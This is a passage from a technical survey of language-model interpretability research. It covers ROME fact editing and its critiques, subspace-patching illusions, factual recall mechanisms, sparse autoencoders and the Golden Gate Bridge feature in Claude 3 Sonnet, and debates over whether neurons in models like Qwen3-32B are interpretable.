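W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

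The matrix C describes how the entries of keys vary together in Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k\* cancels the denominator and gives v\*. For any other key k, the output moves in the same direction, scaled by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*. If this ratio is 0.1 for another landmark's key, the output for that key changes by a tenth as much. The added matrix has rank one because it is the product of one column and one row.

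Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, their collection of false statements to insert into a model. The table gives results for 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL.

| Method | New fact preferred | New fact preferred in paraphrases | Neighbouring facts still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
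| MEND (a second network predicts the changes) | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Neighbouring facts are about similar subjects with the same original answer, such as other landmarks in Seattle. All three scores compare only the probabilities of the old and new answers, so a score of 100 percent does not mean that the model always produces the new one.

After an edit stating that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as collaborating with a fellow physician and credited him with the first vaccine. The edit affected text beyond its original wording, but the model generated false details to fit it. ROME also edits facts in only one direction. Changing a fact about the Space Needle does not change the model's answer when it is prompted for Seattle's iconic landmark, and changing that answer requires a separate edit.

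The researchers applied ROME at different tokens and layers. It worked best at the subject's last token, and paraphrase scores peaked at layer 18, close to the peak in the traces. They took this agreement as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

### Tracing does not predict where editing works

The agreement was between two averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues made the comparison fact by fact, using 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J already recalled correctly. If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, editing a given layer should work better for the facts that tracing locates there. Researchers usually edited GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but tracing located many facts outside that range, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

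Edits at layer 6 nevertheless succeeded for nearly all facts. The correlation between the tracing effect at that layer and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result was similar when Hase and colleagues scored paraphrases and neighbouring facts, used other editing methods, or switched to GPT-2 XL. They also tried tasks that seemed closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or training the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject. Tracing explained at most a further 3.2 percent of the variance in any of these tasks.

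The residual stream suggests why an edit can succeed in a layer that did not store the fact. Every layer adds to the stream, so a layer that normally contributes nothing to "Seattle" can, after an edit, add a vector strong enough to outweigh the other layers' contributions. A successful edit shows that later parts of the model respond to that vector, but it doesn't show that the edited layer held the original fact. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing identifies where activations carry the information, while editing identifies where a change will alter the output. Tracing still helped in choosing which token to edit, since edits at the subject's last token work best on average. If the middle layers are interchangeable, as Meng and colleagues conjectured, edits should succeed in many of them, so success in any one layer is weak evidence of where a particular fact is stored.

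### Waking a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a more specific way for an intervention to succeed in the wrong place. It arises when researchers patch only one direction of an activation, as in distributed alignment search (DAS). With v a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

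Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three neurons:

h = (x, 0, x)  output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it is always zero. Only the third carries x to the output. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the value from a run on 5, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The neurons change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have found where the network represents x, but it left the third neuron unchanged and used the difference in the first neuron to activate the second.

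This can easily happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, the MLP's output matrix W maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity cannot affect the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues therefore test a direction in two ways: they remove the part that has no effect and patch only the rest, and they patch the whole layer. On the indirect-object task, patching a learned direction in the layer 8 MLP reduced the logit difference by 46.7 percent. Without the ineffective part, the reduction was 13.5 percent, and patching the whole MLP slightly increased the difference. A direction in the residual stream passed similar checks. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 141 percent, and patching only the part that the name-mover heads can read reduced it by 128 percent.

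They found the same problem with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching a learned direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared under both checks. They also showed that any such patch has a corresponding rank-one edit, and that an intervention along one direction closely approximates ROME in layers 20 to 35. Removing the ineffective part of that direction reduced the approximation's success almost to zero. A rank-one edit can therefore work by creating a new pathway through an MLP that isn't involved in recalling the fact, which would explain what Hase and colleagues observed. Such an edit still does its job of changing the model, but its success doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited MLP.

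In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They argued that natural variation in activations will usually include some directions that later weights ignore, so a correct explanation can fail the check. In the three-neuron network, removing the ineffective part of the third neuron's own direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, but only if the vector is left at its shortened length. When it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, patching gives the full 5. The same is true of the remainder of the supposedly illusory direction, so the check cannot distinguish the two directions on this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledged that rotating the hidden layer would make the illusory direction look like the real one. Their case depends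 on treating attention heads and MLPs as meaningful boundaries in a real model.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The patch in the layer 8 MLP changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. In the factual experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so patching along it may only make the model return the other answer. These objections help defend DAS when researchers test it on new examples. They do much less to support the inference that a fact is stored where an edit can change it, because ROME also fits its new value to a single fact.

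### Recall in three steps

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) asked how information reaches the prediction. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple". Their main method, attention knockout, stops the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over several adjacent layers.

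The model first enriches its representation of the subject with related information. To measure this, the researchers projected the activation at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. Cancelling the early MLPs' contributions reduced this share by about 88 percent, while cancelling attention's contributions reduced it by less than 30 percent.

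Next, the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token. Blocking that token's attention to the words outside the subject lowered the answer's probability by 35 to 45 percent. Blocking its attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60 percent, but at later layers.

The model then extracts the attribute from the subject at the last token. For 68 percent of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, the output of at least one attention layer, when projected onto the vocabulary, had the final answer as its top token. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own representation, so attention did more than copy the top-ranked token. In 30 percent of these extractions, an attention head's weights also linked the subject to the answer. Attention heads may therefore store part of the association, although causal tracing results had suggested that they mainly carry information. The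 projection onto the vocabulary is approximate, especially in early layers.

### Where facts sit in newer models

MLPs do not appear to be equally important for factual recall in all model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but reports that attention matters more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes early-layer neurons in seven models that seem to represent particular people or places, but the causal evidence is clear only for Qwen2.5-7B. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) reports that causal tracing still finds localised effects when the prompt is spoken, but they are weaker than with text.

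In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for sets of layers that are enough to recall a fact about a subject but fail if any layer is left out. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's representation through only selected layers and filled the skipped ones with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set, usually deeper and longer. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds when it changes a necessary step in this process, wherever the knowledge comes from.

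How well a model recalls a fact may also depend on how the question is worded. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed individual facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B. In 48 percent of testable cases, the model could already retrieve a fact in one question format but did not retrieve it in another by the expected point, even though it could handle that format for other facts. They then searched four trained models for neurons and heads specific to one fact in one format. For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing these parts reduced accuracy on the target fact in the target format by 29 to 89 percent, but by no more than 8 percent on the same fact in other formats or on other facts in the same format. Because the search favored separable parts, it shows that such parts exist but does not rule out overlap between formats. Elhelo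 and colleagues warn that an edit made in one format may leave the old answer in place in another, though they infer this from their results and did not test it by editing.

Edits also often fail to spread to facts that follow from them. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should also place it in France, but Makelov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such consequences often failed to appear. Recent measurements are sparse. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied a benchmark of these ripple effects to 100 edits in masked diffusion models, which write by filling in masked words, and in two ordinary language models. Accuracy on other facts about the edited subject, which should have stayed the same, was 41 to 65 percent in the ordinary models and 51 to 73 percent in the masked diffusion models. But the benchmark scores only edits that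 first take hold, between 18 and 99 of the 100 depending on the condition, so these ranges cannot be used to rank the models. ROME's edits can also leave evidence in the weights, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses their rank-one form to identify the edited layer.

The evidence for causal accuracy is good for activations at the subject's last token, where tracing and knockout give consistent results, but it does not establish which weights hold a fact. Coverage is narrow because most of the experiments use short prompts that the model already completes correctly. The findings are only partly stable, since they vary with the model family and the question format. Alternative paths through the model make necessity hard to establish. The evidence of usefulness to people concerns the editing tool. Fifteen volunteers judged text from ROME-edited models more consistent with the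 new fact, but somewhat less fluent, than text from models fine-tuned with limited weight changes. None of these studies tested whether knowing how recall works helps anyone predict a model's factual errors.

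## The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers studying factual recall chose a fact and then looked for the activations that carried it. Their methods cannot list what else the activations contain, and single neurons do not provide a good list either, because many are polysemantic. In May 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that they had decomposed activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model, into millions of features, including one that represented the Golden Gate Bridge.

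A feature is readable if a short description fits the inputs that activate it. It is causal if changing it alters the output in a way that fits the description. It is a unit of the model if the model's computation uses this feature rather than some other division of the same activations. The bridge feature is readable and causal, but it is much less certain whether such features are also units of the model.

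### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied networks so small that they could choose the features themselves. Each input x was a list of feature strengths. The network compressed the list into a shorter vector h and then tried to recover it:

h = Wx  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. When all five features were active on every input, a network with two dimensions stored only the two most important, at right angles. When the features were rarely active, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

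Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are only 72 degrees apart, so the features interfere. Suppose that A to E are the features in order around the pentagon, each direction has length 1, and every entry of b is −0.31. The network then recovers the following values when the active features have strength 1:

| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
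| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The negative bias removes the interference when A is active alone, but it also weakens A. When A and C are active together, the network loses both and wrongly recovers B. If each feature is independently active on 1 percent of inputs, two or more are active together on about 0.1 percent of inputs, compared with 81 percent if each is active on half of them. Superposition therefore works well only for sparse features, which are rarely active.

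The first entry of h responds to all five features, so anyone who studied it alone would find it polysemantic. The features are still present as directions in h, which someone has to find.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for these directions using nothing but recorded activations. Its encoder calculates how active each feature in a large dictionary is, and its decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions:

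fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + aᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here x is the model's activation vector, x̂ is the reconstruction, fᵢ is the activity of feature i, and dᵢ is its direction. Training adjusts all the other quantities to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which keeps most features at zero on any one token, and λ sets their balance. Without the factor |dᵢ|, training could reduce the penalty without making the features sparser, by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long. The training objective doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent. People or language models describe the features afterwards, usually from the texts that activate them most.

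The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If x consists of one feature of strength s along a direction of length 1, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2 instead of f = s. Several variants avoid this shrinkage. TopK SAEs, which Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied to GPT-4 in 2024, drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold and leaves values above it unchanged. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and train each dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself.

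### Why the bridge feature was convincing

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the sparsity penalty to train three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and in each one, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token. The bridge feature comes from the largest SAE.

To test how specific the feature is to the Golden Gate Bridge, the researchers asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well about 1,000 activating examples matched the feature's description. The examples with strong activations all matched closely. Those with weaker activations were less specific, and some involved other San Francisco landmarks or similar bridges.

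The researchers found it harder to test whether the feature responds whenever the bridge comes up. As a basic check, they used the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Greek. In every example, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. A feature that detected only the English name would have failed both checks.

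To test its effect, they fixed the feature's activity at a chosen value α and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE could not reconstruct:

x_new = x + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ

With α set to ten times the feature's normal maximum, Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers had interpreted the feature from texts in which it was active but steered it on prompts where it was inactive, so the result adds evidence beyond those texts. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a steered version, "Golden Gate Claude".

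Still, a value ten times the maximum never occurs in normal use, so the result, like those from edits to facts, shows that later layers respond to a direction when someone adds it, but not how they use it at ordinary strength. Other features in the study provide more detailed causal evidence. One responded to many kinds of bug in Python, C and Scheme, such as a misspelled variable or division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in English prose. Amplifying it made Sonnet produce an error message for correct code. Setting it to a large negative value made Sonnet give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. Another feature represented functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. When the researchers amplified it on code that multiplied 1 by 2, Sonnet answered 3.

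Removing features that are active at their ordinary strength tests more directly whether the model uses them. For the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", the researchers removed each active feature and measured the remaining gap between "sad" and "happy" in the model's prediction. The two most important features represented a wish to be alone and sadness. Several of the most active features responded only to particular words, such as "alone", and mattered less to the answer. Sonnet therefore uses some of these features to produce its answers, at least on the few prompts the researchers examined this way.

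### What the dictionaries leave out

The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in Sonnet's activations. This figure does not show how much the missing part matters to the model, so researchers also run the model on the reconstructions and measure its prediction loss:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

If the original loss is 2.0 nats, zeroing the activations raises it to 8.0, and using the SAE's reconstructions raises it to 2.6, then the SAE recovers 90 percent of the increase caused by zeroing. An increase of 0.6 nats is large for a language model, and the percentage sounds high because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much more. When Gao and colleagues passed GPT-4's activations through an SAE with 16 million features, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing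 power.

Larger dictionaries cover more concepts, but many of their features go unused. About 2 percent of the features in Sonnet's smallest dictionary were dead, meaning inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 65 percent in the largest. Sonnet could name every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. The researchers estimated that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. They thought it likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full set, and that finding every feature in every layer by the same method would take more computation than training Sonnet did.

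The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. One feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. However, because different sets of features can represent the same information, it is harder to say which ones the model itself uses. The smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. Because of this effect, called feature splitting, the number of features for San Francisco depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

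Feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is harder to notice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) give the example of a dictionary with one feature for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The first feature may stay inactive on "lion", even though "lion" fits its description.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents "lion" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the animal and one for the initial letter. Using a separate feature for each gives a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along their sum, which has length √2, reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of only about 1.41λ. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by making "lion" an exception to the general feature, although the model may make no such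 exception. The exception would not be visible in the texts that activate the general feature most.

### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE recovers the model's own units, retraining it with a different random seed should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK SAEs on identical data with different seeds and matched each feature in one SAE to one in the other. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder vectors gave the same match and both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, the SAEs shared 42 percent of 32,768 features for Pythia-160M and 30 percent of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35 percent of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

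Features found in more dictionaries were easier to describe on average, but some found in only one also had accurate descriptions. Agreement between dictionaries was higher for SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs, and it fell as dictionaries grew. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE decomposes the activations in a useful way but doesn't provide a complete list of the features a model truly uses.

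In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75 percent of the others. This figure may be higher partly because these SAEs had fewer features. The matching rule was also looser, since it compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other SAEs or almost none.

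Removing the unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower activity. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface forms. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3 percent for stable features.

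Taken together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space from one seed to the next, so they were not simply noise. Their individual directions differed, much as two maps can describe the same plane with axes pointing in different directions. For these features, a new seed mostly changed how the SAE divided the region. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these reconstructed the activations about as well as before. Seed dependence is therefore mainly a problem for claims about single features, and less so for those that most seeds find. Sonnet's weights are not public, so outside researchers cannot check whether a bridge feature would reappear with a new seed.

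### Readable features in random networks

A feature's readability is also weaker evidence than it first appeared. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each sampled feature, and a model then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in Pythia-6.9B, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest models.

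As with the probes on randomised copies of BERT, random layers probably preserve enough of the input's structure to give readable results. As a control, Heap and colleagues destroyed that structure by giving each occurrence of a token a fresh random embedding, and the description scores fell to near chance. They also found that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features in the random networks remained tied to one or a few. The description scores did not reflect this difference. Sonnet's bridge feature, which responds to the bridge in different languages and in images, is unlike the simple token features in the random networks.

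In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs recover the right features when these are known. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, but the other three recovered almost none. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance without finding the features that generated the data.

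They then trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, keeping some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the "frozen" version, each decoder direction was fixed at its random starting direction.

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder |
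|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the editing test, the researchers transfer selected features from one city to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The soft-frozen SAE did as well as the trained one, so a successful intervention does not show that training found the right features.

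However, the soft-frozen version is less random than it sounds, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction that was perpendicular to it at the start. With its decoder completely frozen, the SAE explained only 58 percent of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, but it still matched a trained SAE at detecting concepts in one setting. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs.

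### Comparisons with simpler methods

An imperfect dictionary might still be the best tool for a practical task. SAEBench, which Adam Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, scores SAEs on eight measures, including absorption, concept detection and targeted editing. In tests of more than 200 SAEs, those that reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity did not reliably score better on practical measures. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, reconstructed activations slightly less well but separated concepts better.

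*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods for detecting a concept and for steering a model's output towards it. The tests covered two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from existing descriptions of SAE features. For steering, a language model scored each output from 0 to 2 separately for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an output that mentioned the concept constantly but ignored the instruction scored zero.

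Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models best, followed by finetuning. For detection, one of the best methods was the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. SAEs did worse than this method on both steering and detection. But the simpler methods had the advantage of learning from 144 labelled examples per concept, whereas the SAEs had only their existing descriptions.

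Poor descriptions may explain part of the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled SAE features by comparing their activity with the tags users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches among features that also had a measurable effect on the output, and tuned the steering strength for each. These features steered almost as well as LoRA, a common finetuning method, but not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting has a built-in advantage, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Their results show that some SAE features are much better for steering than AxBench suggested. But their method needs labelled data, and it keeps only concepts that have a good match in the dictionary.

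In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar gap in detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe on the raw activations worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt absent from its training data. Probes limited to a few SAE features did distinctly worse on the new kinds, and the team reduced its work on SAEs.

All these comparisons used concepts that someone had already named. Defenders of SAEs argue that SAEs are mainly useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for features representing black and white pieces, but the network represented pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent. A probe for colour builds in the wrong assumption, whereas an SAE doesn't require researchers to choose a concept in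 advance. In Sonnet, an example about deception activated a feature for internal conflict, which Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted.

They also compared each feature with a probe made from the same few positive and negative examples they had used to find it. They could not interpret the probes' directions, and steering with them usually did not work as expected, even where steering with the feature did. This is consistent with AxBench, which had many more examples for each concept. With enough labelled examples, a simple probe or a prompt is usually the better choice. An SAE is more useful when labels are scarce or when researchers do not yet know what to look for, as long as they test what it finds by other means. An SAE also describes only the activations at one point in the model, which is one reason Anthropic later used transcoders to study how features combine.

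There is good evidence that the interpretations of the bridge feature and a handful of others in Sonnet are causally accurate, but the researchers chose these features because their interpretations were clear. Coverage is limited, since some London boroughs have no feature. Stability varies between features in the models where researchers have measured it, and nobody outside Anthropic can measure it for Sonnet. Amplifying the bridge feature is enough to make Sonnet mention the bridge, but this does not show that the feature is necessary for Sonnet to answer ordinary questions about it. The comparisons measured how well the methods detect a concept or steer towards it, but did not test whether a dictionary of features is useful for predicting a model's behaviour or correcting its faults.

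## Neurons in Qwen3-32B and the dispute over which parts to explain

Sparse autoencoders are worth training only if a model's own neurons are hard to describe. Much of the evidence that they are came from automated description, in which a language model writes a short description of what activates a neuron and researchers score how well that description predicts the neuron's activations. The first scores, in 2023, were very low. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that most neurons in current models are easy to understand. His best-known estimate is for Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

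### How to score a description

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI applied automated description to neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 was given passages that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation marked on each token, and generated a description of what they had in common. A model then received the description and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. In this method, called simulation scoring, the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 9 and 1 and the predictions are 0, 2, 8 and 0, the score is 0.95. Doubling every prediction would leave the score unchanged, because correlation ignores scale.

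Detection scoring takes less computation because the scoring model predicts only whether a passage activates the neuron. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for example, GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons and used each description to classify 20 new examples, ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. The score is the average accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5. Neurons in an experimental model that keeps only its most active neurons scored 0.866. This was 43 percent higher than the score for an ordinary model with the same loss, so the ordinary model scored about 0.61.

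Detection is a lenient test when the inactive examples are random text. A description as broad as "medicine" would score well for a neuron that responds only to drug doses, since few random passages are about medicine.

About 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure in the OpenAI study. Anthropic researchers reported a similar result that year for a small one-layer model. They rated neurons on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* later found SAE features much more interpretable than neurons, even when only the most active neurons counted.

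### The case for readable neurons

Qwen3-32B, like most recent models, computes a neuron's activation as a product:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here x is the MLP's input from the residual stream, and g and u are the neuron's input weights. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that is close to zero for large negative inputs and leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged. The first factor therefore acts as a gate, while the second can be positive or negative. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions. Each sign of the activation is called a "pole".

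Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would count as two clean poles, so the estimate does not mean that 90 percent of neurons do only one thing. The 90 percent figure also can't be compared directly with the 1.7 percent from 2023, which came from a different kind of measure on a much older model.

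Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to respond during training to things related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined two unrelated things. Under superposition, by contrast, a network short of neurons groups unrelated things together because they rarely interfere, so the grouping is arbitrary. The training history matters because an ingenious reader can find some connection between almost any two things after the fact.

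Cammarata also reinterprets the evidence from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that first persuaded him and other researchers that neurons were tangled. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which he now attributes to a V shape they share. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. When he retrained the network with newer architectural improvements but the same data and size, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than more arbitrary mixtures.

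The essay presents all this as an informal working hypothesis. Its percentages depend on what counts as "one thing", such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two, and on which activations the researcher ignores as too weak. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, so including weak activations makes its job look broader. Cammarata examined some sets of neurons more closely and found that, when he considered strong activations, about 97 percent were not arbitrary mixtures, but he describes these samples as relatively small.

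### Sparsity, modes and descriptions

Cammarata also co-authored the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It uses a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it tests the general claim rather than the 90 percent estimate. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

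The researchers first ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the selected experts on each run, and the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent, which would be about 0.06 nats on a loss of 2.0. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

They then grouped each neuron's activations by cause and effect instead of by topic. For each activation, they traced the earlier neurons that produced it and the later ones it affected. They clustered these subcircuits into modes, so two passages about different subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same causal role in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for "tornado". Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

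AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons by running experiments on them, and the researchers evaluated these descriptions in four ways:

- **Detection:** a judge model predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage, with 95 percent accuracy against random text.
- **Mode classification:** this concerns whether a judge can tell which of a neuron's modes is at work.
- **Simulation:** guessed activations replaced the real ones in the high-activation range and recovered 73 percent of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. If ablation did 10 units of damage and at best 8 were restorable, this would mean recovering about 5.8.
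- **Input synthesis:** a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

This version of simulation is more demanding than the one from 2023, because the guesses must work inside the model as well as correlate with the real activations. Input synthesis is also hard to pass with a vague description. But neither test shows that neurons are better units than other directions in the same space. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts. Tigges and colleagues therefore included random directions as a baseline in their analysis of what neurons compute. If random directions had equally few modes, the small number would reflect the method or the texts rather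 than anything specific to neurons.

### How much there is to read

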